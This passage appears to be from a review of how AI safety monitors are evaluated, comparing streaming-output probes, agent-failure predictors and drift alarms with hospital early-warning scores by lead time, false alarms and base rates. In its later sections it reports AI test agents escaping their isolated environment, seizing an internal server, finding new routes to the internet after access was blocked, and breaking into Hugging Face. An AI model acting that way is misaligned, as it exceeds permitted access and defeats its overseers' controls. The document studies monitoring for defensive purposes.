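Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test on commercial products, described in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. They installed a monitoring platform at two British hospital groups and ran past chest X-rays through two commercial AI tools as if the images were arriving live. The platform used no labels. For each finding, such as a suspected abnormality, one CUSUM chart was set to detect a doubling in the odds of a positive result and another to detect a halving, after adjustment for age and sex. Each chart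 had about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study.

The tools' outputs stayed stable for most findings, with only a few drift alarms. Ten findings with two charts each would produce one false alarm on average. Luis and colleagues had no labels, so they couldn't tell which alarms were correct. The monitor for unusual images would also flag somewhat under 10% of images even if nothing were wrong, because its threshold is just above the 90th percentile. The results for inputs and outputs cover only one of the two hospital groups, because the platform had deleted the other's raw data after 30 days. Several of the researchers, including the first author, work for Newton's Tree, which supplies the platform.

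The platform also recorded how often staff accepted the tools' findings. The acceptance rate was stable at one hospital group and rose over the ten sessions at the other. Luis and colleagues interpret the rise as a possible sign that readers were coming to rely on the AI too readily. If so, acceptance could rise while a tool was getting worse, and a hospital that used acceptance instead of labels to judge the tool would mistake the decline for an improvement.

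## Alarms during a response or an agent's run

A drift alarm is based on many answers and can take weeks to go off. Other monitors follow a single answer as a model produces it, or a single run of an agent, and their alarms are useful only if they come within seconds or a few steps.

A monitor that checks a model's output can do response classification, failure detection or early warning. Suppose a chatbot's answer is 400 tokens long and turns harmful at token 200. With response classification, the monitor judges the finished answer, and the service can withhold it unless the user has already read it on the screen. With failure detection, the monitor raises an alarm after the harm begins, say at token 230, and the service can stop the rest of the answer, but about 30 tokens of harmful text already exist. With early warning, the only one of the three that has a positive lead time, the alarm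 comes at, say, token 150, and the service can stop the answer before any harmful text appears.

Most tests of these monitors give only one score per response, so they can't show which of the three jobs a monitor does well. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) proposed PREWARN, a test procedure that scores each job separately.

### How PREWARN works

PREWARN needs responses that people or software have labelled as failed or healthy, with the onset marked in each failed one. The researchers first choose a false-alarm budget, such as 5% of healthy responses. They run the monitor on a validation set and pick the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the healthy responses raise an alarm. One token above the threshold is enough for an alarm, so the budget covers the whole response, however long it is. They then keep that threshold, run the monitor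 on separate test responses, and record where the first alarm falls relative to the onset. (For harmful content, where a missed failure can cost more than a false alarm, they suggest fixing the share of missed failures instead.)

They studied repetition, not harmful content. Language models sometimes get stuck on a phrase or passage and repeat it until they reach the length limit. This wastes computing time and spoils the answer, but it is not dangerous in itself. Repetition suits a first test because it happens fairly often and people can usually agree on where it starts.

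De Negri and colleagues used three open models of similar size, Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and medical reasoning. In the main test set of 365 prompts, 3.2% of Apertus's responses ended in a loop, compared with 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's.

The language model Claude Sonnet 5 read every response that reached the limit and quoted the words where the loop began. A human reviewer then checked each verdict for the test responses. The reviewers confirmed at least 97% of the loops but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of them, depending on the model. On Apertus, 13 of 139 onsets were off by 256 tokens or more, and Claude had placed ten of those too late. When the labeled onset is too late, an alarm raised after the loop began can look like an early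 warning. The main Apertus probe had a median lead of 190 tokens by Claude's labels and 172 by the reviewers'.

The researchers put the onset at the first token of the first cycle. If a loop is 100 tokens long, a reader would see no repetition until 100 tokens after the onset. Putting the onset later, such as at the start of the second cycle, would make every alarm look earlier relative to it.

Most of the monitors were linear probes, which combine a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token) into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. A "frozen" probe leaves the model unchanged and adds almost no computation.

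### Equal AUROC, different warnings

A whole-response AUROC measures how well the highest token score in each response ranks loops above healthy answers. On Apertus, four monitors had AUROCs between 0.998 and 0.9998, so they look interchangeable.

One of the four was a rule that flags only the last token of a response that reaches the length limit. It ranks responses almost perfectly, because every loop runs to the limit and very few healthy responses do. On Llama and Mistral, it had the highest AUROC of all the monitors in the main comparison. But the rule's median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the onset, when the response had already ended.

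De Negri and colleagues also rearranged the scores of three probes to show how little AUROC depends on timing. In one version they shuffled each response's token scores. In another they kept only the highest score and set the rest to the minimum. Neither change affects the highest score, so the AUROC stays the same. At a 1% budget, the first alarm preceded the onset in 24% to 43% of loops with the original scores, 95% to 96% with the shuffled scores, and 1% to 2% with only the highest score. Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, since it moves scores from late in a response to its beginning.

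A team that chooses a probe by AUROC alone may miss one that flags many more tokens before the onset. The researchers trained probes in 27 ways and ranked them by AUROC and by how many of the 256 tokens before the onset they flagged. The two rankings agreed only weakly. At one layer of Apertus, the probe with the highest AUROC flagged less than a third as many of those tokens as another probe whose AUROC was 0.0003 lower.

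### What a looser budget buys

The table shows how the frozen probes performed at three false-alarm budgets. The PPV values are estimates based on the test set's failure rates. For PPV, an alarm counts as correct if the response looped at all, even if the alarm came late.

| Model and budget | Actual false-alarm rate | Loops with an alarm | Of these, alarm before onset | Median first alarm | Estimated PPV |
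|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 1% | 1.4% | 98% | 43% | 38 tokens after onset | 70% |
| Apertus, 5% | 5.6% | 100% | 66% | 172 before | 37% |
| Apertus, 10% | 10.7% | 100% | 75% | 253 before | 24% |
| Llama, 1% | 1.2% | 97% | 18% | 250 after | 87% |
| Llama, 5% | 5.4% | 100% | 59% | 137 before | 61% |
| Llama, 10% | 9.6% | 100% | 72% | 368 before | 47% |
| Mistral, 1% | 1.5% | 89% | 8% | 300 after | 85% |
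| Mistral, 5% | 5.2% | 99% | 26% | 108 after | 64% |
| Mistral, 10% | 9.3% | 99% | 38% | 57 after | 50% |

On Apertus and Llama, the probe is good at detecting loops that have already begun when the false-alarm budget is 1%, and it usually warns of them in advance when the budget is 5% or 10%. The detection rate barely changes, so sensitivity alone doesn't show the benefit of accepting more false alarms. On Mistral, the median alarm is late at every budget, perhaps because the signal of a coming loop is weak, or absent until the loop starts.

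Chance does not explain how often the probes' alarms on Apertus and Llama come before a loop starts. At a 5% budget, they precede about 60% or more of all loops, while random alarms would precede only 8% to 10%.

At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, a lead of 172 tokens is about three and a half seconds. Software could stop or restart the response in that time, but a person could not review it. The researchers have not yet tested any such intervention.

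The published medians can also be compared with the logarithmic rule from quickest change detection, though De Negri and colleagues did not do this. Under that rule, each halving of the false-alarm rate adds the same delay, so tightening the budget from 5% to 1% should add 2.3 times as much delay as tightening it from 10% to 5%. On Apertus, going from 5% to 1% added 210 tokens and going from 10% to 5% added 81, a ratio of 2.6. The ratio was 1.7 on Llama (387 and 231 tokens) and 3.8 on Mistral (192 and 51).

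These ratios fall on both sides of the prediction, and three budgets per model are too few to confirm a curve. The theory also assumes a detector that adds up evidence, as CUSUM does, while a probe can raise an alarm on one token. A tenfold cut in the budget delayed the median alarm by 291 tokens on Apertus, 618 on Llama and 243 on Mistral. If the formula applied, the 291-token delay on Apertus would correspond to a *D* of about 0.008 per token, the value for a shift of one eighth of a standard deviation.

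### How many alarms are warnings

At a 5% budget, 1,000 Apertus responses would produce 32 correct alarms and 54 false ones, a PPV of 37%. But some of the correct alarms come after the onset.

Multiplying PPV by the share of alarms that came before the onset gives the share of all alarms that were true early warnings:

| Budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 16% | 7% |
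| 5% | 24% | 36% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 34% | 19% |

A stricter threshold always raised PPV, but on Llama and Mistral it eventually lowered the share of alarms that were warnings, because more of the correct alarms came late. For repetition, a loose false-alarm budget may still be sensible, because a false alarm causes one unnecessary restart, while a missed loop can waste thousands of tokens.

The thresholds did not carry over well to other kinds of prompt. On competitive programming and medical questions, which the researchers had excluded from training and validation, thresholds meant to allow alarms on 5% of healthy responses allowed them on only 0.3%. The share of alarms that came before the onset fell from 66% to 46% on Apertus, from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. The probes may have lost part of the signal on unfamiliar material, but the thresholds were also effectively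 stricter than those for the 1% budget had been. Resetting the thresholds on the new prompts might recover some of the warning time.

PPV was higher than the base rate would suggest. For Apertus, loops were about 16 times rarer on these prompts, at 0.2% of responses. At the original false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule would put PPV at about 3%. It was roughly 40%, based on 24 loops and some 36 false alarms, because false alarms also became rarer.

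Response length alone may account for part of the early warning. On Apertus and Llama, the onset usually comes after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well by flagging long responses. The probes did flag more tokens in longer healthy responses.

The researchers also tried "adapted" probes, which retrain small additions to the model's lower layers and need a second pass through those layers. These probes flagged more than twice as many of the 256 tokens before the onset. But the share of alarms that came in time rose only from 66% to 70% on Apertus, from 59% to 66% on Llama and from 26% to 31% on Mistral. Most of the extra flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm.

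### Streaming monitors of harmful content

The best-known early result for harmful text comes from Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*. Their streaming content monitor scores each token as the model produces it and stops the response once it has classified a set number of tokens as harmful. Raising that number reduces false alarms but lets more text through. The monitor reached a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) above 0.95 after processing an average of 18% of the tokens in a response, close to the score of monitors that wait for the whole response.

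An alarm after 18% of a response may still come after the harm has begun. Li and colleagues found that harmful words were spread roughly evenly through harmful responses, which averaged about 416 words, a third of them labelled harmful. The first 18% would then be about 75 words, about 25 of them harmful. The stopping rule also waits for tokens that the monitor considers harmful. Such a monitor can usefully limit the damage, but the 18% figure doesn't show that it warned in advance. Showing that would require the position of each alarm relative to the first harmful word.

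The monitor can also see the prompt, which may help it reach early verdicts. Almost all the harmful responses in the dataset (12,677 of 12,837) answered harmful prompts. A rule that called a response harmful whenever its prompt was harmful would be right for 79% of the dataset before the model had produced any tokens. The monitor does much better, but the overall score doesn't show how much the first 18% of the response added.

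To label harmful words in the training data, Li and colleagues asked a language model which sentences were harmful, then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences. They chose this rule after two other methods gave unreasonable results. It is a practical way to label 29,000 responses, but it can mark an ordinary noun as harmful because the sentence around it is. The labels therefore show where harm begins more reliably to the nearest sentence than to the nearest word.

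Later studies mark the first unsafe sentence but differ in how they score alarms that come before it. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) try to forecast from the text so far whether the likely continuations will be harmful. According to De Negri and colleagues, the paper counts an alarm as timely if it comes at any point up to the end of the first unsafe sentence. The evaluation of Qwen3Guard, another streaming monitor, credits only alarms raised within that sentence and lists earlier ones separately.

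Suppose the first unsafe sentence runs from token 200 to token 220, and three monitors raise alarms at tokens 150, 210 and 260. The first rule treats the alarms at 150 and 210 as equally good. The second counts only the alarm at 210 as a hit. PREWARN counts the alarm at 150 as a warning with a lead of 50 tokens, and the other two as detections with delays of 10 and 60 tokens. A monitor designed to forecast harm could therefore rank first under one rule and get no credit under another.

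False alarms are just as hard to compare. De Negri and colleagues note that the timing test for Qwen3Guard contained only unsafe responses, so a monitor that raised alarms at random would not be penalized for false ones. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), fix the false-alarm rate on responses without the failure, but they give no separate credit for an alarm before a labelled onset. A test of harmful content would need both a fixed false-alarm rate and separate credit for these early alarms to produce figures like those for repetition.

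### Warning that an agent's run will fail

An agent's run usually ends with a verdict on whether the agent completed its task. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a monitor on these verdicts alone. After each step, a small recurrent network updates its estimate of the risk that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon. A horizon of three limits the estimate to failures that are about to end the run, while an unlimited horizon includes failure at any later step.

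They tested it on more than 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks, whose tasks included using websites, serving customers and working at a command line. They set each threshold so that the monitor would raise an alarm on about 10% of successful runs. Averaged over the horizons, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. The table compares the shortest and longest horizons. Lead is the share of the run that remained after the alarm, with missed failures counted as zero.

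| Benchmark | Horizon | False-alarm rate | Failed runs caught | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| τ²-Bench | Unlimited | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |
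| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

On three of the benchmarks, the longer horizon caught somewhat fewer failures but gave a much longer lead. On TerminalBench, for instance, the monitor missed about 12% of failures instead of 4%, but the average lead rose from 22% of the run to 62%. Huang and colleagues suggest that detection can fall because a longer horizon labels many steps as risky long before the run fails, which makes the threshold harder to set. The trade-off doesn't always occur, since the unlimited horizon improved both detection and lead on WebArena.

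Reporting sensitivity without timing would again have been misleading. A simple method that looks for unusual patterns of activity caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its alarms came with only 4% to 8% of the run left, which in most cases is too late to save anything.

The false-alarm rate on τ²-Bench exceeded 10% at every horizon and reached 13.1% at one. The method limits the rate only on average over many possible calibration sets, so the rate for a single threshold can exceed the limit.

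PPV is high on these benchmarks partly because failures are common. At the unlimited horizon, the test counts imply a PPV of about 81% on τ²-Bench and 94% to 96% on the other three benchmarks. Most runs on those three fail, and an alarm on every WebArena run would be correct 78% of the time. If only one run in a hundred failed, a monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity as on τ²-Bench would have a PPV of about 8%.

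### Lead from the end and lead from the error

Huang and colleagues measure lead back from the end of the run, so an alarm can have a positive lead even if it comes after the first error. In a customer-service run they describe, an agent tried to restore a phone's picture messaging. It repeated several repairs, never changed the phone's network mode from 2G, and gave up at step 20. The alarm came at step 13, a lead of 35%, after the agent had already spent several steps on repairs that could not work. Stopping the run at the alarm would have saved the operator up to seven steps.

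It is unclear when the mistake happened in this run, because the agent failed by leaving something out, and an omission has no obvious first step. Measuring lead time from the end of the run avoids that problem and is reasonable if the aim is to save computing time. But if the danger is one irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's records, whether the alarm came before the action matters much more than how many steps were left after the alarm.

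The monitor might also achieve a long lead by recognizing the task rather than detecting a problem in the run. Every task in the test set also appeared in the training data, with other runs, so the monitor could learn which tasks agents usually fail and raise an alarm as soon as the first steps reveal the task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the monitor on new tasks or new agents.

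Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, instead timed alarms relative to the error. They studied systems in which several agents work together, and defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In some runs they inserted this error themselves, and in others several language models proposed and checked candidates for it. After each step, their monitor, a 7-billion-parameter language model, either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and agent.

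The monitor raised an alarm in 2.4% of the runs without errors and identified the exact step in 59.5% of the failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model given the same job, raised false alarms in 43.2% and found the step in 54.0%. Since the small monitor was better on both measures, a different threshold can't explain its advantage.

But this tests detection, not early warning. Until the decisive error occurs, the correct verdict is "continue", so an alarm one step ahead counts as wrong. Among the failed runs with an alarm, the step that the monitor named was off by an average of 0.59 steps, but this measure treats a step too early the same as a step too late. For someone who wants to stop an irreversible action, that difference is the most important one.

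The low false-alarm rate also comes from unusually clean runs. Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its goal, even if the agents later recovered. Removing these runs makes sense for training because they contain real warning signs. In ordinary use, though, agents often make mistakes and correct them, and a monitor's false-alarm rate on such runs would probably be higher than 2.4%.

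Predicting misconduct before it happens is a harder test. De Negri and colleagues describe PreAct-Bench, by Xu, da Silva and colleagues (2026), which cuts each run just before the agent's first openly unethical step. The task is to predict whether the agent will go on to take that step. This tests early warning, but the benchmark uses equal numbers of good and bad runs and sets no fixed limit on false alarms, so the alert burden can't be calculated from the results.

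### From a score to an alarm policy

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether probes with good AUROCs also make good alarms for agents. On two of four benchmarks, the probes had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. With a 5% false-alarm budget, they caught 64% of the cases on the first and 72% on the second. With a 10% budget, they caught 74% and 78%. The benchmark with the higher AUROC had the lower detection rate at both budgets.

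Gao also objects to measuring false alarms per step when a monitor can raise an alarm at many steps of one task. The chance of a false alarm grows with each step, as it does with repeated readings on a ward. At 1% per step, a run of 37 steps, about the average on TerminalBench, would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. PREWARN and PrefixGuard avoid this problem by setting the false-alarm budget for whole responses and whole runs.

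On ST-WebAgentBench, another benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent runs without the failure to set the threshold, and concluded that this was too few even for a 10% budget. The resulting threshold produced no false alarms, but Gao did not report this as a success and treated the monitor as having no valid threshold.

Twenty-three runs without a false alarm are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate above 10%. Even if the true rate were 12%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 23 independent runs. Ruling out a rate above 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 runs without a false alarm. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59, above 1% takes 299, and above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The runs must all be independent and similar to those the monitor will later be used on.

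## Whether AI alerts can be assessed like hospital scores

Hospital researchers can compare two scores fairly by setting both to catch the same share of events, then counting the false alarms and the hours of warning. The argument for assessing AI alerts the same way is that they too come from a score crossing a threshold. But the conclusion depends on five more premises, each needed for a different measure.

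| Premise | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| The event has a date | Lead time and detection delay |
| Someone learns the outcome of cases without an alert | Sensitivity |
| The base rate is known and stable | PPV outside the test |
| Acting on an alert doesn't erase the outcome | The count of correct alerts |
| The monitored party doesn't adapt | Whether past results predict future ones |

Hospital scores don't fully satisfy all five either, so what matters is how much further AI alerts fall short.

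### Dating the event

The time of transfer to intensive care only approximates when the illness started, but every hospital score can be measured against it. Drift may have no such shared reference date. Failed responses from a language model are easier to assess, because a reviewer can usually mark where a loop or a harmful passage begins.

The difficulty returns when harm builds up over many conversations, because no single message is the onset. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message can look harmless on its own and worrying only as part of a longer pattern.

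Even an event that investigators have dated precisely can have several lead times. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI dated the Hugging Face compromise to 11–13 July and listed the signals that came before and after it.

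| Signal | Date | Time relative to 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| A team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | About 26 May | About 46 days before |
| First security alert | 27 June | 14 days before |
| Second alert, after an internal server failed | 5 July | 6 days before |
| Third alert | 19 July | 8 days after |
| OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 days after |

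The lead time is 14 days if counted from the first alert, as Edelson and colleagues did on hospital wards, but minus eight days if counted from the alert that led OpenAI to discover the intrusion. Hugging Face had by then already disclosed the break-in, on 16 July.

The two early alerts concerned a different event, in which agents took control of a server inside OpenAI, starting on 26 June. The alert on 27 June detected that event about a day after it began. Responders traced the activity to the right test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the second alert, OpenAI took the server offline, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs as missed or not acted on, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. These signs gave OpenAI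 time to act, but reporting a 14-day lead time would credit the monitor with predicting an intrusion that nobody inferred from its alert.

The third alert raises the opposite problem, because counting it as a detection of the intrusion would credit the monitor for what was partly luck. The activity that triggered it played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI discovered the connection only while investigating.

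In another case, the event has an exact date and the warning came months earlier. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", then the company's criterion for telling the police.

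The lead time was about eight months, far longer than that of any hospital score. The alert would count as false under a 24-hour horizon and correct under a one-year horizon, although the longer horizon would also count alerts that preceded an attack by chance. The reviewers were also judging a different question, whether violence was imminent. They may have been correct that it was not, eight months before the attack, and still have made the wrong decision.

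The case also has more than one alert to assess. The automated flag was a hit and led to the ban, but the lack of a referral to the police was a miss at a later stage with a higher threshold. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) describes about a dozen employees debating whether to act on posts in which the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, the reviewers recognised the danger, and a better score would not have changed the outcome.

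### Cases without an alert

A hospital learns what happened to its patients whether or not a score raised an alert. In drift monitoring, the labels may arrive late or never. With a chatbot, staff mostly look at the conversations the monitor flagged, so they usually don't learn about the ones it missed.

Some misses come to light because of later events. OpenAI discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account only after her name became public, according to O'Leary's letter. The company's system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. A similar miss involving someone who never made the news would probably have stayed hidden.

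The obvious remedy is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day. Its monitor flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers find 500 of those harmful. The PPV is 50%, but the sensitivity is 500 ÷ (500 + misses), and nobody knows how many misses there are. Staff then read 30,000 random unflagged conversations and find no harm.

The sample rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates of missed harm above 1 in 10,000, because at that rate about 5% of such samples would contain no missed harm. In general, when a sample contains no misses, the limit is about 3 divided by the sample size. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 10 million conversations would include 1,000 misses, twice as many as the monitor caught, so its sensitivity could be anything from 33% to 100%.

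With a range that wide, nobody can set two monitors to the same sensitivity. Staff could find no harm in either monitor's sample of unflagged conversations even if one monitor caught 40% of harmful conversations and the other caught 90%.

Increasing the sample size reduces the uncertainty only slowly. To show that the monitor catches at least 90% of the harm, staff would have to rule out more than about 55 misses among the 10 million. They would need to read some 540,000 conversations and find no harmful ones. At two minutes each, this would take 18,000 hours, or a year's work for nine or ten people. A monitor that only just met the 90% target would still fail the test 95% of the time, because a sample that large would contain about three misses on average.

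This uncertainty barely affects specificity. The 500 false alarms are 0.005% of the harmless conversations whether the monitor missed no harmful conversations or 1,000 of them, because almost all conversations are harmless.

Two monitors can also be compared if both screen the same traffic and people review everything that either one flags. OpenAI made such a comparison for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, early internal tests suggested that the new classifier could cut the images needing review by 48% and still find roughly as many abusive ones as the existing system. If both systems screened the same images, the unknown total of abusive images is the same for both, so their sensitivities are about equal, even though neither is known. Images flagged by the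 new classifier were also about twice as likely to be abusive. This is consistent with the 48% reduction, since the same number of correct alerts among 52% as many flags gives 1.9 times the PPV.

That compares the two systems at matched sensitivity without knowing what they missed. It can't show whether both find 95% of the abusive images or 30%, and it doesn't work between companies with different traffic. Researchers sometimes estimate the total number of cases from the overlap between two monitors' catches. If each monitor catches 90 cases and 81 are the same, the estimate is 90 × 90 ÷ 81, or 100. This assumes that the monitors miss cases independently, but two classifiers trained on similar examples tend to miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low.

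### Base rates in AI services

Hospitals know their base rates, which were a few per cent at both Yale and Wigan. Few published figures exist for AI services. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some of the most detailed, though they are initial estimates.

| Possible sign in a conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
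| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so its two columns don't measure quite the same thing.)

As on the wards, the rate depends on the unit counted. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and are seven times as common among users. If reviewers checked 30,000 unflagged messages and found no such signs, the true rate among unflagged messages could still be as high as 0.01%. That sample therefore couldn't exclude the possibility that a monitor misses about as many of these messages as OpenAI thinks exist.

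These rates also measure only signs in text, and a person can be in crisis without writing anything that shows it. The estimates depend on a detection system that makes errors. OpenAI describes the trade-off between precision and recall in a footnote, and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the reported numbers.

A small change in specificity can greatly change the estimated share of users with real signs. Suppose a classifier flags 0.07% of users and catches 80% of those with real signs. If it raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.09%. If it wrongly flags 0.06% of the other users, only 0.01% of all users are correctly flagged, and the true rate is about 0.0125%. Lowering specificity from 100% to 99.94% therefore cuts the estimate by a factor of seven. OpenAI did not give the sensitivity or specificity behind its figures, and it expects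 that the estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change.

A software update can also change the base rate suddenly. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% in these areas. If half of a monitor's alerts on such responses had been correct before the update, this improvement in the model would reduce that share to between 17% and 26%. The monitor would look much worse even if its sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same.

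The difference between a test and real use can be even larger. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it during the cybersecurity test. The rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. If a monitor's alerts were right half the time in the test, they would be right about 1% of the time at a hundredth of the base rate.

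The base rate of mass violence is so low that most alerts will be false even when specificity is excellent. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of users. Suppose that 10 of 500 million users will carry out an attack within a year, and that a monitor wrongly flags only 0.01% of the others. That gives 50,000 false flags. If reviewers then dismiss 99% of these and never dismiss a real attacker, they would refer 500 harmless people to the police along with at most 10 dangerous ones, a PPV of about 2%.

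Under the decision rule, a PPV of 2% could be good enough if a referral that stops an attack prevents at least 50 times the harm that a referral causes. Many people would accept that stopping a mass shooting meets this threshold. But the harms include police visits to wrongly referred people, who may have been writing fiction, and a loss of privacy for everyone whose messages the system scans.

The Tumbler Ridge case can't supply the missing numbers. People know about the flag because an attack followed it, so the case adds one correct alert to the table but doesn't show how many similar accounts OpenAI flagged that belonged to people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the account if it discovered it today. That amounts to lowering a threshold after missing an event, and the number of false referrals that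 will result is unknown. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that figure. Without knowing how many accounts were flagged and what the referrals led to, readers can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few.

### When a response changes the outcome

When treatment prevents the event an alert predicted, the alert can look false. Hospitals can avoid this problem by first running a score without showing staff its alerts, as the Amsterdam hospital did with its blood-culture model. Similarly, an engineer who retrains a model after a drift alarm can keep the old version running in the background and check whether it really got worse once labels arrive. This check fails if the model's advice affects which cases get labels, as the blood-culture model's advice would.

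Monitors of generated text are in some ways easier to check than hospital scores, because hospitals can't rerun a patient's illness. When a monitor stops a response, researchers can let the model continue from the same point in a closed test and see how the response might have ended. Continuations vary because the model's choice of words is partly random, so researchers can run many of them to estimate the risk. If seven out of ten turn harmful, the monitor's high risk estimate was justified.

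The method is harder to apply to agents, because a faithful replay also needs a copy of every website and computer the agent was using. It doesn't work at all for a person's behaviour outside the conversation. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the referral may have prevented one or there may never have been any danger. The more often referrals succeed, the more of them will look like false alarms. Recording alerts without acting on them would distinguish the two cases, but a company could hardly justify measuring the system's PPV by watching people plan violence and not intervening.

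Police findings from the visit would be better evidence than whether an attack follows. A weapon or a written plan shows that the danger was real when OpenAI made the referral, even if nothing happens later. OpenAI intends to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. A count of referrals in these reports would show the alert burden on the police, but only the findings from police visits would give some idea of the PPV.

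A ban also limits later monitoring. Once OpenAI closes an account, the monitor receives no more data from it, and the user's later messages may come from an account with no history. On a hospital ward, by contrast, an alert usually leads staff to take more readings.

### Monitored parties that adapt

Patients don't try to keep their breathing rate below the alert threshold. Most drift is also unaffected by monitoring, except in cases such as fraud, where people change their behaviour because they are being monitored.

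People who misuse a chatbot have a reason to avoid detection, and O'Leary's letter mentions attempts to evade OpenAI's safeguards. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations, but then a third of the people responsible change how they write, and it catches only 30% of their harmful conversations. Overall sensitivity falls to 70%, and the number caught each day falls from 500 to about 390. Staff who see only the falling count may conclude that there is less harm.

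Agents can adapt without trying to avoid a monitor. In the first week of July, OpenAI blocked the access its agents had been using and removed a credential they shared. By 8 July, agents had found another way to exchange messages and had reached the internet again. OpenAI attributes this to their attempts to solve the test they had been given. A monitor tuned to June's activity might have had a different sensitivity to July's.

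OpenAI also ran the automatic review system from its products on recordings of some of the runs involved in the incident, and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is useful evidence that the activity was detectable. But those agents had been working without the review system, and if it had flagged and blocked their actions, they might have done something else. This is less of a problem with recorded patient data, because a score calculated later doesn't affect the disease.

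### What can be measured instead

A false-alarm budget is the easiest measure to maintain because it requires only harmless traffic, and nearly all traffic is harmless. If reviewers can handle 1,000 false alerts a day from 10 million conversations, the budget is 0.01%. But a monitor can meet this budget and catch nothing. De Negri and colleagues suggest holding the share of missed failures constant instead, but developers can do that only on a test set with known failures. On live traffic, they don't know which failures the monitor missed, so they need other evidence about its sensitivity alongside the budget.

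A developer can measure a monitor's sensitivity with planted cases, much like the simulated outbreaks that Kleinman and Abrams used. The developer can write conversations with a known harmful passage, or record agent runs with a known fault, and mix them with ordinary traffic on a test system. If the monitor catches 270 of 300 planted cases, its sensitivity to such cases is 90%, give or take three or four percentage points. The developer can then set the thresholds of two monitors so that each catches 90% of the planted cases, and compare their false alarms and delays much as Edelson and colleagues compared NEWS and eCART.

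That figure applies only to the kinds of harm the developer thought of. If half of the real cases resemble the planted ones, and the monitor catches 90% of those but only 20% of the rest, its true sensitivity is 55%. Planted cases can also be harder than typical real ones. OpenAI chooses difficult conversations for its own pre-release tests and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Adding real cases that were missed earlier is valuable, but these include only the misses that someone eventually found.

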